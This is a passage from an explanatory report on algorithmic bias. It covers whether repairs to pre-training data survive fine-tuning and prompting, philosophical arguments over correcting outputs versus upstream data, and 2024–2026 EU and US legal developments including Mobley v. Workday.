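Counterexamples can correct the bias if the whole model is retrained. Salman and colleagues put a square on pictures from every class in the new data, so that the square no longer predicted the class. Retraining all the layers removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

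A similar effect appeared with age and gender. The pre-training pictures contained too many older men and younger women. Even after the model's last layer was retrained on equal numbers of women and men, balanced by age, the model was still more likely to call men old. In the test with dog pictures, the strength of the effect after adaptation did not depend on how many of those pictures had contained a square. Cleaning up only part of a pre-training dataset may therefore achieve little.

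### Bias under prompting

Many companies adapt a language model only by writing prompts, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* tested four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on sentences that mention two workers and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often a model chose that worker for "he" than for "she", once using the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations of the text and once using its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. Across occupations, the two measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above with up to 100 worked examples in the prompt, even when those examples contradicted the stereotypes.

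A high correlation means that the same occupations lean in the same direction, but the size of the bias can still differ. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias was 22.0 points in continuations and 9.9 points with a simple prompt. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced Mistral's average bias from 40.9 to 34.1 points, but the correlation between the two versions was 0.99.

A forceful prompt could break the pattern in some models. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B that all the workers in the stereotypically female occupation were men and all those in the stereotypically male occupation were women, the correlation became −0.62. The same method left it at 0.87 in Falcon. The researchers conclude that developers should make pre-trained models fairer, but they did not repair one, and they do not claim that one bias causes the other.

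### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the later stage changes the model and what that stage's data contain. Prompting changes no weights, so associations from pre-training remain. Retraining only the last layer leaves most of the model as it was. A model retrained in every layer on hundreds of thousands of biographies can easily relearn their gender patterns, whatever developers removed beforehand. If the new data contain no examples of a feature, as with the yellow square or the word "gay", the old association can survive even when every layer changes.

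To repair the model, Steed and colleagues edited word vectors at its input, while Jin and colleagues trained the whole model on a task close to the final one. Steed and colleagues consider the two results compatible because both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned before.

Measurement and model type may also matter. Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities before fine-tuning with success rates afterwards, and using different measures can hide a connection between bias at the two stages. *Bias after Prompting* used the same measure at both stages, but its models were much larger than RoBERTa and generated text one word at a time, whereas RoBERTa fills in missing words.

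A company that fine-tunes a small classifier on its own records should therefore examine those records first. A company that only prompts a chatbot depends much more on what the developer did in pre-training and post-training. To find out how much of a repair to pre-training text survives post-training, researchers would have to pre-train one model on the repaired text and another on the original, give both the same post-training and compare their decisions. Salman and colleagues ran a comparable test with images. The language-model studies changed weights, fine-tuning data or prompts instead, so they cannot show how much of the repair would survive.

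## Arguments over whether a fair output is enough

Repairing training data and activations takes work, and later training can undo some of the repairs. If a developer can make a system's decisions fair at the last step, it is reasonable to ask whether anything else needs fixing. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree on the answer, partly because they disagree about what makes a decision fair.

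### The case for judging outputs

A system harms people through what it decides or shows, as when a lender refuses an applicant a loan or somebody sees a picture that demeans a group. A vector inside a model does not harm anyone by itself. If a chatbot associates Howard University with Black Americans but the association never affects how it treats a Howard graduate, it is hard to say whom the association has wronged.

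Some philosophers think stereotyping can be wrong even when it causes no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* raises this possibility about searches for "Black girls" that returned mostly pornography. But even on this wider view, the wrong would be in what the search engine showed people.

We also judge people mainly by their conduct. An employer does not discipline a recruiter for a prejudice that never affects how she treats anyone, and could not inspect her mind to find it. The encyclopedia cites the legal scholar Michael Selmi's remark that the human mind can be the ultimate "black box". The comparison with algorithms is imperfect because courts do ask about a recruiter's reasons, but they ask about the reasons that led to a decision, not about associations that played no part in it.

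Outsiders can often check outputs without a company's help. ProPublica's journalists tested COMPAS by comparing its risk ratings with later arrests, without needing to see how the tool worked. Checking activations requires access to the model, which most commercial developers do not give.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, quotes a technical argument from Jon Kleinberg and others. They advise decision makers who care about the make-up of the group they select to leave the prediction method alone and change how they use its results, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. They reason that making the predictions worse would only throw away information.

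### What an audit can miss

An audit covers a limited number of cases. If an auditor tests 1,500 randomly chosen applications and finds no discrimination, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or 2,000 in every million applications. That limit holds only if later applications resemble the tested ones. In the experiments on hidden associations, training reduced stereotypes in reading exercises, but they persisted in bedtime stories.

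An audit also covers only some groups. The encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Lily Hu that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for every possible group unless it is perfectly accurate. In the lender's table, 54 of the 60 people in group B who scored 0.9 repaid. If 29 of the 30 homeowners among them repaid but only 25 of the 30 renters did, the score would be too low for the homeowners and too high for the renters, and an audit that compared only groups A and B would miss this.

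These gaps are a good reason to look inside a model, because its associations may help predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested. But the harm the auditor fears is still a future output, so someone who judges systems by their outputs can accept this point and respond by testing more widely and monitoring the system after release. Internal checks also have gaps, since they cover only the attributes and layers that somebody thought to examine.

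### True scores and recorded scores

Equal rates can hide mistakes about individuals. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain how by separating the traits on which a decision should depend, the traits an institution can observe, and the decision itself. A college might want students with grit, for example, but can observe only how applicants rate themselves in a survey. The observed data have structural bias if they distort the traits of some groups more than others. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found this problem in the SAT, a US college admissions test, whose verbal questions worked differently for Black students.

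Nobody can observe the true traits directly, so a claim that a decision is fair depends on an assumption about them. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

- **"What you see is what you get":** The record is roughly accurate, so people with similar records should get similar decisions.
- **"We're all equal":** The groups have similar true traits, so a gap between them in the record is a distortion, and both groups should get similar decisions overall.

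A remedy based on a false assumption can discriminate. Equal admission rates put a group at a disadvantage if it really is better qualified, but following a record that exaggerates the difference puts the other group at a disadvantage.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use this framework to explain why people who want to avoid amplification may choose different tests. They measure amplification against the gap between groups in the true trait. Someone who believes the groups are equal in that trait should test for demographic parity, and someone who trusts the recorded data should test for equal error rates. Predictive parity, which is closely related to calibration, does not limit amplification under either assumption. They treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, and they do not offer a method for forcing a model to pass because that would treat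 "the symptom rather than the cause".

Suppose ten people from a disadvantaged group apply to a college that wants to admit everyone with a true score of at least 85. Past disadvantage has lowered the recorded scores of five of them by 20 points.

| True score | Recorded score | Should get in | Gets in with a cut-off of 85 | Gets in if the college takes the top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | Yes | No | Yes |
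| 95 | 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90 | 70 | Yes | No | No |
| 85 | 85 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | 60 | No | No | No |
| 75 | 75 | No | No | Yes |
| 70 | 50 | No | No | No |
| 65 | 65 | No | No | No |
| 60 | 40 | No | No | No |
| 55 | 55 | No | No | No |

The usual cut-off admits two people, although four are qualified. If the college knows that four in ten applicants from other groups get in, it can lower this group's cut-off to 75 and admit four people from this group too. That corrects the number admitted, but the college has taken the person with a true score of 75, who lost no points, over the one with a true score of 90, who lost 20. An audit of admission rates would not detect this mistake.

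If all ten people had lost 20 points, their order would not have changed. Lowering the group's cut-off to 65 would then admit the same four people as adding 20 points back to every record, so correcting the output would have the same result as correcting the records.

When the loss is uneven, an upstream correction does better than an output correction only if the college knows which applicants lost points. If it knows only that the group lost ten points on average and adds ten to the score of every applicant in the group, then with a cut-off of 85 it would admit the same four people as the output correction, including the wrong one.

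An employer could use equal interview rates to hide discrimination. Friedler and colleagues recall an example from Cynthia Dwork and others, in which an employer invites under-qualified minority candidates to interviews so that the interview stage looks fair, then hires only white applicants. Checking who was hired would expose this trick but not the college's mistake, because the college's final numbers are right.

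A fairness requirement on outputs can sometimes undo an error in the data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers data that wrongly record many of one group's successes as failures. It proves that the most accurate decision rule satisfying equal opportunity on those data can also be the most accurate on the true data, if the errors are not too common and the other group is large enough. Demographic parity and equal error rates do not work under such broad conditions.

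Equal opportunity has this advantage because it compares only people recorded as successes. In the first lending example, 70 people in group B would repay, but the files show only 65. If the five missing people are a random sample of the 70, the other 65 still give a good estimate of how often the lender approves group B applicants who would repay. If staff mislabelled mostly renters, the estimate could be wrong. An equal opportunity rule amounts to a separate threshold for each group, as *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) notes, so it is an output correction.

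### Accurate decisions that compound an earlier wrong

The college's records were wrong about what five applicants could do. Suppose instead that bad schools had left those five less prepared, so their recorded scores were accurate. Whether the missing 20 points would still count as a distortion depends on what the college wants to measure. Friedler and colleagues point out that this could be achievement at the time of application or potential at birth.

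Hellman (2023), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that decisions based on accurate data can still extend an earlier injustice, and that more accurate data will not prevent this. Hellman defines compounding an injustice as taking the injustice or its direct effects as a reason for a decision that makes the harm worse. Her main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who applies for life insurance. Amy is more likely than other women to die while the policy is in force, even if she leaves her abuser. An insurer that sets her premium to match this risk charges her more because she was abused.

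Adding to a victim's troubles does not by itself compound an injustice. Eidelson recounts Hellman's example of someone who opens a business near a competitor weakened by a robbery. The new business makes the effects of the robbery worse, but it compounds the injustice only if the owner opened it because of the robbery or the difficulties it caused.

US courts have applied a similar idea to employment. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) discusses a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court barred a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. A seniority system can exclude workers in this way even when its records are accurate.

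Hellman treats the duty to avoid compounding injustice as one reason that other reasons can outweigh. An employer may still reject someone whose poor schooling left them without the skills for a job. She accepts that the principle may decide only close cases, though she thinks it should decide Amy's. But an insurer that charged abuse victims average rates could lose customers to competitors that charged them more, so a law may be necessary. Hellman cites one count that found 42 US states have banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

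Finding different predictors may not help. In another of Hellman's examples, employers' racial discrimination has lowered a man's salary. To avoid relying on income, a lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but discrimination may have affected all three. Hellman thinks machine learning could find predictors that past injustice has affected less, but only if developers explicitly direct it to.

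Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. Amy's premium may trouble us partly because she is already badly off through no fault of her own. That concern would apply equally to someone whose higher risk came from an inherited illness. Hellman leaves open whether institutions should also avoid compounding misfortune.

Eidelson himself objects to accurate selection because of its future effects. When inequality follows race, employers have reason to use race as a sign of skill, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills. Segregated social networks then spread the disadvantage. Even a selector who always predicted the best performers correctly would help to sustain this pattern. The argument applies however the inequality arose, but it supports a remedy only if the remedy works. If a bank relaxed its standards and many of the new borrowers lost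 their homes, Eidelson's view could favour the stricter standards, even though they produce a larger racial gap.

The two views differ on some real cases. A minimum height for prison guards, which the US Supreme Court considered in 1977, excludes more women than men. Hellman acknowledges that her principle does not apply here, because no earlier injustice made women shorter. Eidelson's principle does apply, because the rule keeps women out of jobs.

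Hellman's and Eidelson's views also seem to imply different things about the ten applicants if the missing points reflect bad schooling. Hellman's reason applies to the five people who suffered the injustice, so the college should worry that its lower cut-off gives a place to someone who did not suffer it. Eidelson's view gives more weight to the group's share of places, which the lower cut-off increases. Both views reject the idea that accuracy alone makes a decision fair, but neither requires the college to change how a model represents applicants.

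### Fair decisions in unjust conditions

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, considers a bail tool that makes no mistakes. In the earlier invented example, 40 of 100 Black defendants and 24 of 100 white defendants would commit misconduct if released. A perfect tool would flag exactly those people. It would be calibrated, and its error rates would be zero for both groups. Yet a court that detained everyone it flagged would jail 40 percent of Black defendants and 24 percent of white defendants.

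Green attributes such differences in risk to past and present discrimination, and says they remain after accounting for biased arrests. He argues that the perfect tool would appear fair but in effect punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them. He calls the usual approach formal because it compares people only at the moment of decision. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, includes examining whether a social hierarchy produced the differences between people and whether the decision worsens that hierarchy.

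Green recommends two kinds of reform. One reduces the differences before people reach court, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing. The other reduces the harm that follows from a high risk score. For example, courts could detain fewer people or offer support to those at high risk. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending. Algorithms can assist with such reforms, and several states already use them to help clear old criminal records.

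This objection applies to most upstream interventions as well as to output corrections. Better labels, new weights and edited activations can change whom a court jails, but the court would still be jailing people for what they might do, even if the tool made no errors. Changing what the score is used for would do more to address the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a higher rate of false alarms for Black people seems unfair if a false alarm leads to prison, but not if it leads to a useful service. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* adds that the debate about biased predictions can distract from the harm of using a system at all, and gives pretrial risk scores as an example.

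Green's argument is more useful to a legislature than to a judge, who must rule on current cases and cannot improve a city's schools first. A more accurate tool could lead to release for a defendant whom a judge would otherwise misjudge. Green grants that a perfect tool might help low-risk Black defendants who would otherwise face stereotyping. He also accepts ordinary fairness tests when the differences between groups do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not deepen one.

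He worries more that risk tools make detention look legitimate and so delay alternatives. But the New York study by Kleinberg and others suggests that a court that wanted to jail fewer people could use better predictions to do so.

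## What upstream repair requires from developers, institutions and law

Green's reforms would mostly need legislation. Developers and banks can repair a model without waiting for new laws, but they need more for this than for changing a cut-off. Repair requires five things that one organisation rarely has together: data on protected attributes, a measure of the true outcome, access to the training data and weights, authority to change the target and categories, and the means to retest the model whenever it changes.

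### Data on protected attributes

Institutions that deal with people directly, such as hospitals, employers and lenders, are the most likely to have data on people's group membership. Without these data, nobody can reweight records by group or check whether a repair worked.

European data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act allowed companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover the employers and banks that use such systems, or the suppliers of other AI.

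The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with Article 4a, which covers these organisations too. An organisation that relies on it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents who has access.
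- No other party receives or sees the data.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if their retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

Two of these conditions could hinder upstream repair. On a plain reading, a bank could not send its applicants' ethnicity data to the company that built its model. And once the bank had corrected a bias and deleted the data, it would have to collect new data to test the model's next version.

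Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Suppliers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but the same amendments postponed it from August 2026 for many systems. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, so suppliers can already use sensitive data to prepare.

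US credit law generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race. The main exception is home loans, for which lenders must ask so that the government can monitor discrimination. KPMG reports that some lenders to small businesses will have to collect similar data from 1 January 2028. Student lenders and credit card companies usually have to estimate race from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did, and any errors in the estimates will affect the repair.

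### Outcomes, data and weights

No organisation has a complete record of true outcomes. A bank knows only which of its own borrowers repaid, and an employer has its managers' ratings of the people it hired. A bank could make trial loans to learn about people it would normally refuse, but a company that only supplies the model can't, because it doesn't lend. Without a better measure of the outcome, a developer can equalise approval rates but may still choose the wrong people, as the college did.

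The developer controls the training data and the weights. A bank that buys access to a closed model can test the model's answers and adjust its own decisions, but it cannot retrain the model or edit its activations. If the bank chooses a model with downloadable weights, it can do both, but it will usually lack the original training data, so it may not be able to find out where a bias came from.

The EU amendments give some buyers more help. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over the original supplier's legal duties. The supplier then has to give that company technical documentation, disclose known limitations and provide targeted access for testing and validation. The regulation does not mention a right to the weights or the training data. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

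### Authority over the model and its categories

Access is not enough if the company can ignore what a test finds. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, a report by the advocacy group the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes the case of Upstart, a company that uses AI to decide on loans. Campaigners had accused Upstart of charging a hypothetical Howard graduate almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than a similar New York University graduate. Upstart changed how its model used information about colleges and appointed a civil rights law firm as an independent monitor.

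The monitor found no proxies for race in the model, but Black applicants still had lower approval rates. It also found alternative versions of the model with smaller disparities. Upstart adopted the monitor's advice on testing but refused to switch models, because the alternatives predicted defaults and early repayments less accurately. The monitor considered the loss of accuracy "so small as to not be meaningful".

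The people a system classifies rarely have any authority over it, although they may notice errors its developers miss. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, did not properly account for housing vouchers, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Housing authorities pay landlords about 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent, so the score made these tenants look less able to pay than they were. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a voucher, was refused a home despite paying her rent on time for 16 years. A landlord could have made allowances for voucher holders, but only SafeRent could change the score. SafeRent settled the resulting lawsuit for almost $2.3 million and agreed to have third parties approved by the plaintiffs validate future scores.

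That settlement gave the plaintiffs a say in who checks the scores, but not in what the scores measure. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates about Smart Check, then ran the pilot despite the council's objections. Stronger participation would let such a council reject a category or target before the developer trains the model. It could also let people state their own race or gender, as participants in Casual Conversations did for gender. Neither arrangement guarantees a fair result, partly because a council may not represent everyone the system affects.

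### Tests after each change

Whoever retrains a model has to test it again, because further training can undo a repair and new applicants may differ from earlier ones. A bank that buys a model therefore needs to know when its supplier updates it. DLA Piper advises companies to specify in their contracts who controls updates and what rights they have to audit the system.

Regulators can also require tests. Earnest agreed to test its models for racial disparities as part of its settlement with Massachusetts. But companies may be able to keep their results private. In June 2026, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company did not have to give the data to the job applicants suing it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

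### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for example by requiring a higher score from Black applicants. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification.

Kim and Eisler explain that an applicant bringing a disparate impact claim must first show that a particular employment practice caused a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative that causes a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Developers can often find such an alternative, because many models may predict an outcome about equally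 well.

Disparate impact law gives a company a reason to look for disparities, but disparate treatment law limits how it may remove them. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs because of race or sex, which rules out some of the simplest ways to correct an algorithm's output.

Upstream corrections may be legally safer, depending on how they use race. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outperformed Black and Hispanic ones. But the Court said that an employer designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A developer who compares several models and chooses one with a smaller disparity seems closer to designing a test than to discarding its results.

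The input correction that Arnold and colleagues proposed for bail is harder to defend on this ground because it depends on each defendant's race. Karvonen and Marks's edit applies the same formula to everyone, but they needed data on race to derive it. How courts would treat such an edit is unsettled.

### US enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

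The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further with a rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for liability under an "effects test". The agency's earlier rules recognised this test, which covered neutral practices that disproportionately harmed a group. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already told Congress it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender's model that never uses race is unlikely to provide such evidence, even if it reproduces an old disparity.

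The same rule restricts a group-aware remedy, the special credit programmes that lenders could set up for disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026).

These changes do not abolish disparate impact claims. Congress wrote them into employment law, and the Supreme Court has accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. The Justice Department's June 2026 memo against such claims guides the executive branch, but a later administration can reverse it. Someone refused a credit card has a harder task, because they would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are making a similar argument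 in a lawsuit they filed against the rule in May 2026.

Some states have kept or added protections, but Colorado has dropped its most demanding ones. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before that duty took effect, the governor signed a replacement law without it. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the new law also drops mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Its remaining protections include notice, the right to correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, human review of an adverse decision. An applicant could use these rights to fix an error in their own file, but not to challenge the choice of what a model is trained to predict.

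Colorado's replacement AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It may still encourage upstream repair, because developers and their customers cannot use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims to each other, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out. In Connecticut, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

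### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit against Workday could clarify when a software supplier is liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because it was plausible that they had delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims continue.

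More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the AI features, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in the lawsuit do not include it.

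The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. If employers can blame the supplier's model and the supplier can blame the employers' settings, neither has much reason to pay for a repair. Holding the supplier liable as an agent would give it a reason to pay.

### A bank and a laboratory compared

Suppose a bank buys a language model from the laboratory that trained it and uses it to assess loan applications. Either organization could correct the model's output or attempt an upstream repair.

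| Who does what | Data needed | Access and authority needed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank corrects its decisions | Applicants' groups, recorded or estimated, and repayment records | Control of its lending rules, within the limits on treating groups differently | Testing and some lost profit |
| Bank repairs upstream | The same, plus fuller credit files and outcomes for refused applicants | The laboratory's cooperation, or a model whose weights the bank can change | New data, losses on trial loans, retraining and repeated tests |
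| Laboratory corrects answers | Test prompts that vary the applicant's group | Control of filters and instructions, which it already has | Testing and harmless requests wrongly blocked |
| Laboratory repairs upstream | Training data with information about groups, plus loan outcomes from banks | Control of the training data and weights, and access to banks' records | New data, retraining and possible loss of ability; editing activations avoids retraining |

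The cost of upstream repair depends on the system. Pre-training a large language model again would cost far more than Amsterdam spent on all of Smart Check, so a laboratory is more likely to edit its model's activations or change its post-training.

The laboratory controls the model but does not have the bank's repayment records, so the two could share the work. The laboratory could produce several versions of the model, and the bank could test each on its own applicants. The bank could then choose the version with the smallest disparity among those that predict repayment well, without sending anyone's ethnicity data to the laboratory.
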